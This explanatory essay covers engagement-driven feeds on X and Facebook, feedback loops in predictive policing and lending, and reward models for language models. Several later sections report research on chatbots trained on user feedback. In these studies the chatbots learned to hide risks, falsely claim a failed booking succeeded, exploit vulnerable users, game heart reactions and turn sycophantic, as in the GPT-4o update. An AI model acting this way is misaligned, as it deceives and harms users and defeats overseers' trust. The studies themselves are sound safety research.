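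A small change can reverse the result. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by Mick, a user who follows each release, reports that the August code gave a predicted click on "not interested" a weight of −43.2. If the chance of that click on the insult is three in a thousand, the insult's score drops by 0.13, to 0.08, and the explanation ranks higher. So two users who are equally annoyed by such posts can get different feeds because one tends to argue and the other tends to click "not interested".

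X has tried to reduce arguing on its platform. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that attract attention by making people angry. He said that X gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

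The change in the published code is more modest. It raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, but only for original posts between people who follow each other. Angry replies to anyone else keep the same weight, so the change works by raising friends' posts above the ragebait. In the example, if the explanation came from such a friend, its score would rise to 0.17, still below the insult's 0.21. If the chance of a reply to it were 1% instead of 0.5%, it would score 0.27 and rank above the insult.

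By early December 2026, the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72 and a like was worth 0.708. X had also begun to check whether posts carry a label for pushing people to reply. According to X, the feed ignores predicted replies to posts with this label, which would reduce the insult's score to 0.01 if the label applied to it. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. Kumari reported in August, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, that X also keeps some systems private, including those that use its AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

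Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, remarked in 2023 that Twitter's formula was very like Facebook's "MSI", short for "meaningful social interactions". Facebook adopted that goal for its news feed in January 2018 and gave comments more weight, saying that exchanges with friends and family were better for people than passive scrolling. In internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, Facebook's own researchers warned that the change rewarded angry and divisive posts, which also attract many comments.

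### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that such failures can occur even when a platform wants only to make its users happy, though putting profit before users may also contribute. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

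Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants. The user looks at posts one at a time.

- With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
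- Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.
- While the reflective self is interested, each post is worth v to it on average. After each post, it remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing.
- Every post costs 1, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

The interested phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post brings a net gain of v − 1. After that the user would like to leave, but can't until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one is a loss of 1. Therefore

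session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The last term appears in both formulas with opposite signs. Each post the user views after losing interest adds one to engagement and subtracts one from welfare. The reflective self knows how visits usually turn out, and stays away altogether if it expects a loss.

The table shows some cases where v is 1.5.

| Content | p | q | Posts viewed | Welfare |
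|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Too much | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot tell the second row from the third. If it continues down the lower rows, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. This would explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

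As the fourth row illustrates, when a platform can change only how moreish its content is, engagement is highest where user welfare is zero. As long as a visit leaves the user with any welfare, the platform can lengthen the visit by making the content slightly more moreish.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since posts that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable. If v is 1.5 + 0.4p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the average session from 10 posts to 11 and increases welfare from 5 to 6. Raising p further, to about 0.9, is over-optimisation in the strict sense, because it lengthens the session to 18.6 posts but reduces welfare to zero.

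The model simplifies by assuming that the mix of posts stays the same during a session and that users can judge in advance what a visit will be worth to them. It also defines what users want as what their reflective selves want. But it explains why a better predictor of engagement would not help, just as better predictions of cost did not help the health program. Engagement systematically overstates the value of moreish content. People also differ in which content they find hard to stop viewing, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, so the error will be larger for some users than others. If those users are concentrated in one group, the result is label-choice bias, though the model does not estimate its size.

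### What it takes to steer the feed

A user who understood all this could try to train the feed by ignoring tempting posts. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how patient such a user would have to be. In this version of the model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long.

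One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer holds the user's attention for longer, so a system that maximises engagement will tend to recommend the singer. Suppose that calm music is worth 1 to the user and the singer 0.8. If the user accepts the singer every time, five recommendations are worth 4 in total. If the user refuses the first one, it is worth nothing, but the system learns to recommend calm music and the next four are worth 1 each, for the same total of 4. Refusing is therefore better only for a user who looks more than five recommendations ahead.

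In general, the user has to look further ahead than

b / (b − a)

recommendations, where b is the value of the better item and a that of the tempting one. If the singer were worth 0.95, the threshold would be 20. The hardest content to escape is therefore content that is almost as good as what the user wants. Users who don't look far enough ahead go on accepting it, and the system has no reason to offer anything else.

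This threshold applies when the system's predictions mostly reflect users with other tastes. If enough people share the user's taste and refuse the tempting item, the system will recommend the better one from the start. So only people with unusual tastes have to steer the system to get a suitable feed.

A button for showing disinterest, such as X's "not interested" option, makes steering easier even if it takes some effort to use. If the effort of pressing it is set at 0.1, and the singer holds attention for twice as long as calm music, the threshold in the first example falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. But Shirali assumes that the system understands every user's strategy perfectly, and real controls seem to work less well. Earlier studies, cited in the audit below, found that even with such controls, users often struggle to get recommendations that match what they say they want.

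### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The models show that what engages users can differ from what benefits them, but not how often this happens. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's choices with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the engagement-based feed would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

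A feed may be full of angry tweets because the user follows angry people, so the chronological set serves as a baseline. Comparing the two sets shows how much anger the algorithm adds. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, with a positive number where the engagement-based feed scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
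| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If anger scores were normally distributed, a difference of 0.47 would put the average tweet chosen by the algorithm above about 68% of those in the chronological feed. For political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75.

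The last two rows are the most relevant to engagement as a proxy for what users want. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so judged by their behaviour, they preferred it. When asked, users said they liked its tweets only slightly more overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

Readers of the feed reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions that the survey covered. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms partly by whether users come back. Strong reactions of any kind seem to have helped tweets rank higher.

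The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users (56% Democrats, against 43% in a national survey), and people do not normally read a feed by rating about twenty tweets in a row. Labelling the tweets' content with the language model GPT-4 gave similar results, so the findings about anger and hostility do not depend only on how the participants read the tweets.

### Values and amplification on X

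*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to make the sample resemble the country. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

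The researchers compared the order of each person's own values with the order of the values that the feed amplified. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The average for the values that the algorithm amplified was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to pick out the posts that suited people less.

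| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts that users liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The mismatch for Democrats appeared in both studies. For Republicans the correlation was close to zero both times and changed sign, so it is safer to conclude that the feed had little relation to their values than that it opposed or favoured them. Participants noticed some of this. Democrats perceived a poorer match than Republicans did, but both groups overestimated how well the feed matched their values.

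Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies did not follow this pattern, especially among Democrats, who may often have been arguing. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but in X's published weights a predicted reply had counted 27 times as much as a predicted like (13.5 against 0.5). A feed that learns from such replies would show these users more posts to argue with.

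Bier's account of ragebait, which comes from inside the company, supports this explanation, but the study did not test it causally. The evidence on replies is also limited. The data on personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, so if the 6.8% refers to those actions, the correlations for replies are based on about 65 replies.

At least part of the partisan difference also has a simpler explanation. Across all users, the feed amplified posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and universal concern. That pattern would probably suit Republicans better than Democrats even if both groups behaved the same way. The posts that attracted the most engagement across the platform also fitted Republicans' values better. Both findings are consistent with earlier work, including a 2026 experiment on X's political effects that found the platform amplified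 conservative content.

Stanford HAI's coverage of the study, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstated the result by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with. Users in the study were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with. The problem seems to come from one rare kind of engagement that has a large weight, which is easier to correct than a problem with engagement in general.

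### When surveys mislead too

Both audits compared two proxies for welfare, people's behaviour and their answers, without measuring welfare itself. There are good reasons to distrust the answers. People give up nothing by saying they want thoughtful journalism, and they may describe the reader they would like to be or give the answer they think the researchers hope for. Economists have therefore traditionally trusted behaviour more than answers.

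The values questionnaire is even further removed from what users actually choose. A post can conflict with a person's values and still be worth their time. Somebody who cares deeply about nature may have good reasons to read an oil lobbyist's post and reply to it. Epstein accepted a version of this point in the interview with 404 Media, speculating that many people want to see diverse content and engage with the other side. That wish may not appear among the 19 values.

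Stated preferences are also biased. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. They found the reverse for political groups on Twitter, where ranking by stated preference mostly removed tweets from the other side. People may be embarrassed to favour their own race but content to favour their own party, in which case asking them what they want would correct the first bias and strengthen the second.

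A good deal of engagement also reflects real demand. Studies found that people often reached politically extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading viewers there. Users' small overall preference for Twitter's engagement-based feed is further evidence of this demand. For hobbies, sport and jokes, what people click on may be very close to what they want.

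But demand does not explain everything. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 study, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and said they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The last two answers are hard to dismiss as good intentions because they concern the service, not the sort of person the user hopes to be, though they are still answers to questions rather than purchases.

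The platforms' own experience gives some support for this. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding users' survey answers to a ranking algorithm can make people more likely to keep using the service. If short-term engagement captured everything users wanted, the surveys would add nothing. Retention is a better proxy than clicks because it depends partly on what users want on reflection, but it is still crude. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user whose visits are worth 1 comes back as reliably as one whose visits are worth 7.

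## Systems that change the people and data they learn from

The last of the four causes of bias is self-altered data. A feed, for example, influences what people want next month, and next month's clicks become its training data. Comparing clicks with survey answers doesn't account for this influence, because it treats what users want as fixed.

A system's decisions, such as where to send a police patrol or which post to show first, change people's behaviour or determine which events are recorded. Developers add the new records to the training data and retrain the system, so its next decisions depend partly on its earlier ones. Ordinary noise averages out as data accumulate, but the errors in this feedback loop can all be in the same direction, so a small initial bias can persist or grow.

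### Two neighbourhoods with equal crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other because they used to patrol the first more heavily. The department has 100 patrols a month, and in either neighbourhood one patrol in ten discovers a crime.

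If the department divides its patrols in proportion to recorded crimes, 60 patrols find six crimes in the first neighbourhood and 40 find four in the second. The recorded totals are now 66 and 44, so the first neighbourhood still has a 60% share, and the new data seem to confirm the old error. If the department instead sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crimes, the error grows.

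| Months | First neighbourhood's share of records, patrols in proportion | The same, all patrols to the top neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 50 | 60% | 93% |

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version that includes chance. An urn contains red balls for one area and black balls for the other. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the patrol discovers a crime. When the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run division of patrols depends only on luck and the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, an area's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

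When the rates differ even slightly, the officer in the urn model eventually goes to the area with the higher rate every day. With rates of 10% and 11%, a proportionate split would be about 48% to 52%.

Reaching that limit can take a very long time. If each area starts with 100 records, then on the average path the second area gets only about two thirds of the patrols by the time the police have recorded 300,000 crimes. The theorem doesn't show that a real department would ever reach the extreme. The loop runs faster when the crime rates differ more and when old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol, a widely used program. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, that started with 609 and 379 past incidents. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area. When old records dropped out, practically all patrols in the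 urn model went to the first area within 1,000 days.

The Oakland data came from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who simulated PredPol's use against drug crime there. They compared its predictions with estimates of drug use based on public health surveys, and found that PredPol would repeatedly send police back to the same neighbourhoods. These neighbourhoods were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), so the loop added to a group bias already in the records.

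Crimes that residents report do not depend on where patrols go, so they weaken the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which the researchers doubt. In their simulations, PredPol remained prone to runaway feedback even when it received many reported crimes.

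Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes, with a larger share discarded where there were more patrols. In the invented example, the department would keep 40% of the six crimes from the first neighbourhood and 60% of the four from the second, leaving an average of 2.4 from each, as it should. The correction brought the simulated patrols back to about the right proportions. It cannot fix records that were wrong for other reasons, such as officers making more arrests in one area for the same behaviour.

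### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sending out a patrol creates records, but other decisions, such as refusing a loan, prevent records from being created. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives examples including courts, which learn whether defendants commit an offence before trial only if they release them, and lenders, which learn whether people repay only if they lend to them. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the outcome is known only for the people selected. The hiring company has the same problem because it never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed.

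Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants and 54 of them repay. Its loan records show that 90% of its approvals were right, but not how many of the 40 rejected applicants would have repaid. The number of correct decisions out of 100 could be anywhere from 54, if all 40 would have repaid, to 94, if all 40 would have defaulted.

Retraining on selective labels can correct a model's errors in one direction only. If the lender's model overrates people from one district, the lender gives them loans, sees the defaults and corrects the model. But if the model underrates people from another district and the lender refuses them all, the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid. The remaining errors are therefore mostly underestimates of people the lender refused. Choosing a better label would not help, because repayment is already the outcome the lender cares about.

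Even without the missing outcomes, an audit can sometimes show that an algorithm could be improved. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' selection rates are. For some yes-or-no algorithms, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

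### When changing people improves the score

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about how people choose, or by making their choices easier to predict. If a user chooses politics half the time and sport half the time, the best possible guess is right 50% of the time. If a month of political stories then leads the user to choose politics nine times out of ten, a system that always guesses politics is right 90% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about how people choose.

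Training a system only on the next click should keep it from learning to change its users, because the benefit of changing a user comes later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a simple game in which cooperating lowers a program's reward by half a point now but raises its reward in the next round by a full point. A program trained only on immediate rewards should never cooperate. Cooperation is a warning sign because it means the program is giving up reward now to improve its own future circumstances.

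With ordinary training, the programs almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which tunes a system's settings by training many copies at once and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the reward was unchanged, large populations now often learned to cooperate, because the copies that had cooperated earlier were collecting the benefits at selection time. Even without this selection, a standard method called Q-learning led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs. Each program's current choice usually matched its previous one, so cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards.

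They found a similar effect in a simulated news service. Showing an article made a user more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the simulation so that users' interests would drift under either kind of training, so the result shows only how much population-based training added to that drift. They also tried regularly moving each program to a different copy of its environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the news service.

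Platforms increasingly train recommenders to maximise engagement over a long period, which directly rewards changing users in ways that make them easier to engage. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected the system to offer. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The study compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained on long-run engagement. It then trained a third with a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

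| Recommender trained on | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users' choices scored slightly below zero when judged by their original tastes. A platform that looked only at engagement would pick this recommender, even though it did worst on both benchmarks. The recommender trained on immediate engagement also moved users in the same direction, but less far.

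These results show that the incentive can exist and that a system can learn to act on it during training, but they don't show that real platforms have changed people this way. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation. Their benchmarks are also debatable. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender and comes to love it has moved away from their original tastes, and few people would call that harm. The researchers agree that a system shouldn't try to keep tastes fixed, and offer the benchmarks only as a cautious way to flag changes that need a closer look.

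### Language models trained on their users' reactions

A chatbot can influence the person who rates it more directly than a feed can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on ratings from language models that simulated users. In each round, the latest version of the model held conversations, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-rated ones and away from the lowest-rated ones.

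One setting closely resembles the recommender problem. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then acted on the advice. Those who tried it had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful action. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

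The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, for example. So in a therapy setting they made only some users gullible and dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. Looking at the average user's experience would reveal almost nothing about this bias.

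The same study found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) later adapted three of the study's settings, using a different training method and 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were exploitable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other half.

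Larger models exploited users less than smaller ones did in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). The therapy prompt gave the model the role of therapist and described the user as vulnerable, and larger models seem to respond to such cues with more caution. In the other settings the only cue was the user's writing style, which larger models were better at detecting and exploiting. When the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one, the correlation moved towards the therapy result.

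Size alone did not protect users even in the therapy setting. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Exploitation is not inevitable, but a good result in one setting is weak evidence about the next. All of these models are much smaller than today's leading systems, and all the users were simulated.

The effects measured in real users are milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly optimised version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of its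 messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

The farewells arose because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages with "bye" twice as likely to get one. The test shows reward hacking on a live service, but not manipulation, because it did not measure whether the chatbot changed its users' beliefs or habits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of another commercial chatbot, reports a similar link between thumbs-up ratings and friendly endings. The chatbot's developers used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate answers, and decided not to train on them directly.

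### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a real feed changes its users comes from an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Researchers paid active American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, chosen at random. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

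| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the changes in the middle column are statistically significant. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation). The algorithm changed opinions on current issues, which are probably easier to shift in seven weeks.

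The effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are less certain than they look in the table, because only 1,206 people had started on the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for the shift in priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. To guard against chance findings, the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (P = 0.004).

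Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people follow to explain why switching the algorithmic feed off does not undo the effects of switching it on. The algorithmic feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these activists would remain in it after the algorithm was switched off. The researchers checked what chronological feeds would have shown people in the switching-on group at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This feedback loop runs through users' own choices. It can arise without any plan to change people, as long as the system shows them posts and lets them follow accounts, which makes the effect last.

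Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release about the study, overstates the evidence by saying the effects were shown to persist after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment did not follow anyone from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. The conclusion combines results from two groups who had chosen their own, different feeds. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see.

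### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

Before this experiment, the best evidence suggested the opposite. During the 2020 American election, Guess and other academics worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the study, published in 2023, found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

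Both studies found that switching off the algorithmic feed had no measurable effect. The Meta study tested only switching off, and its users had already been on the algorithmic feed, so its null result cannot show that the algorithm had never influenced them. But the X experiment doesn't show that it had, because Facebook and Instagram differed from X in ownership, users and content, and nobody has run the switching-on experiment there. Studies that paid people to leave Facebook fit the explanation based on followed accounts, since leaving also removes those accounts. In a 2018 study, leaving reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 study, it reduced support for Trump, although that effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

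### Where the slant came from

The algorithm's political slant was modest. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The algorithm shifted the feed much more strongly away from news organisations, whose share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and towards entertainers and activists.

Optimising for engagement could explain this without political intention. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. If conservative posts attracted more reactions in 2023, a politically neutral formula would have promoted them. This explanation is supported by the 2024 finding that the posts with the most engagement on X fitted Republicans' values better. However, posts also collect more likes because the algorithm shows them to more people, so we cannot tell from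 like counts whether the likes or the promotion came first.

The owner's choices are another possible cause. Elon Musk had bought the company more than six months before the experiment, but did not publicly endorse Trump until about a year after it. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners, so Musk cannot have started the pattern, though later changes may have strengthened it. These explanations are also hard to separate, because if one side's posts provoke more replies, the platform's choice to weight replies heavily has political effects whatever the motive.

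The pool of posts may also matter, because the algorithmic feed includes posts from strangers, and conservative activists may have produced more of the kind that spreads well. Gauthier and colleagues compared one complete feed with another, so the ranking formula and the pool of posts changed together. Their experiment can show that the algorithmic feed as a whole shifted opinions, but not which part was responsible.

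To separate the causes, researchers would have to rank the same posts with different weights, or apply the same weights to different pools of posts. Outsiders can do some of this with a browser extension, which another team used in 2025 to move hostile political posts up or down in X's feed. They found that this changed affective polarisation. But an extension can only rearrange posts that X has already selected. Testing the selection would require X's cooperation, or at least a promise not to change the algorithm during the study, which the 2023 researchers did not have.

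## Reward models and the biases they pass to language models

People at X choose the weights in its ranking formula, and anyone can read the ones it publishes. A chatbot's developer usually has no such list for its reward model, which can have billions of parameters fitted to people's choices between answers. Nobody sets how much the reward depends on an answer's length or tone, so researchers have to measure this by scoring many answers and comparing the results.

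### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score r of an answer y to a prompt x. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a rater preferred.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

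e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73% of raters prefer one answer to another, the best fit puts it one point ahead.

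The developer then trains a language model against these scores. With a KL penalty, the aim is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the original policy, π is the trained one, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z,

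where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores g points more than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(βg). Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how a small difference in scores can have a large effect.

### How a rater's taste becomes part of the reward

Suppose a user is sure that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for confirmation. One answer briefly corrects the user, explaining that the wall is far too narrow. The other agrees warmly and adds three confident paragraphs of history. The raters, who have not looked it up, find the correction more convincing by 1 point, but they also like the other answer's length (worth 0.4 points), confidence (0.5) and agreement with the user (0.6). The wrong answer leads by 0.5 points overall, so 62% of raters choose it.

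A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score the wrong answer half a point higher. Suppose the original language model gives the correction 80% of the time and the wrong answer 20% of the time.

| Strength of training (β) | How often the model gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 10 | 97% |

A preference that 38% of the raters did not share ends up deciding almost every answer.

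A single comparison doesn't show why raters preferred one answer, so a reward model can learn to reward any feature that sets that answer apart. Only other comparisons can show which features mattered to the raters. A reward model can overrate padding because raters like length for its own sake, in which case the labels themselves are biased. It can also do so because raters like accuracy and the accurate answers in the training data happen to be longer, so the model uses length as a shortcut. Collecting more comparisons in which the shorter answer is the accurate one would solve only the second problem.

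### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day, the company began restoring the previous version.

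OpenAI combines several reward signals in training. The GPT-4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

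A new signal can outweigh the primary one even if the primary one still works perfectly. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it 0.5 points above. Training discourages flattery if the new signal has less than 60% of the primary signal's weight, and encourages it if the new signal has more.

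OpenAI's release checks did not measure sycophancy, and they missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the evaluation and trial results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, so it was unlikely to show that the signal was misleading.

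The episode is strong evidence that a sycophantic model can do well on a developer's usual measures. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings alone caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI did not publish how much each change contributed.

### Values that the raters did not choose

A reward model learns preferences from raters, but because it starts as a language model, it also keeps some of what that model learned from its original training text. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had the models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer.

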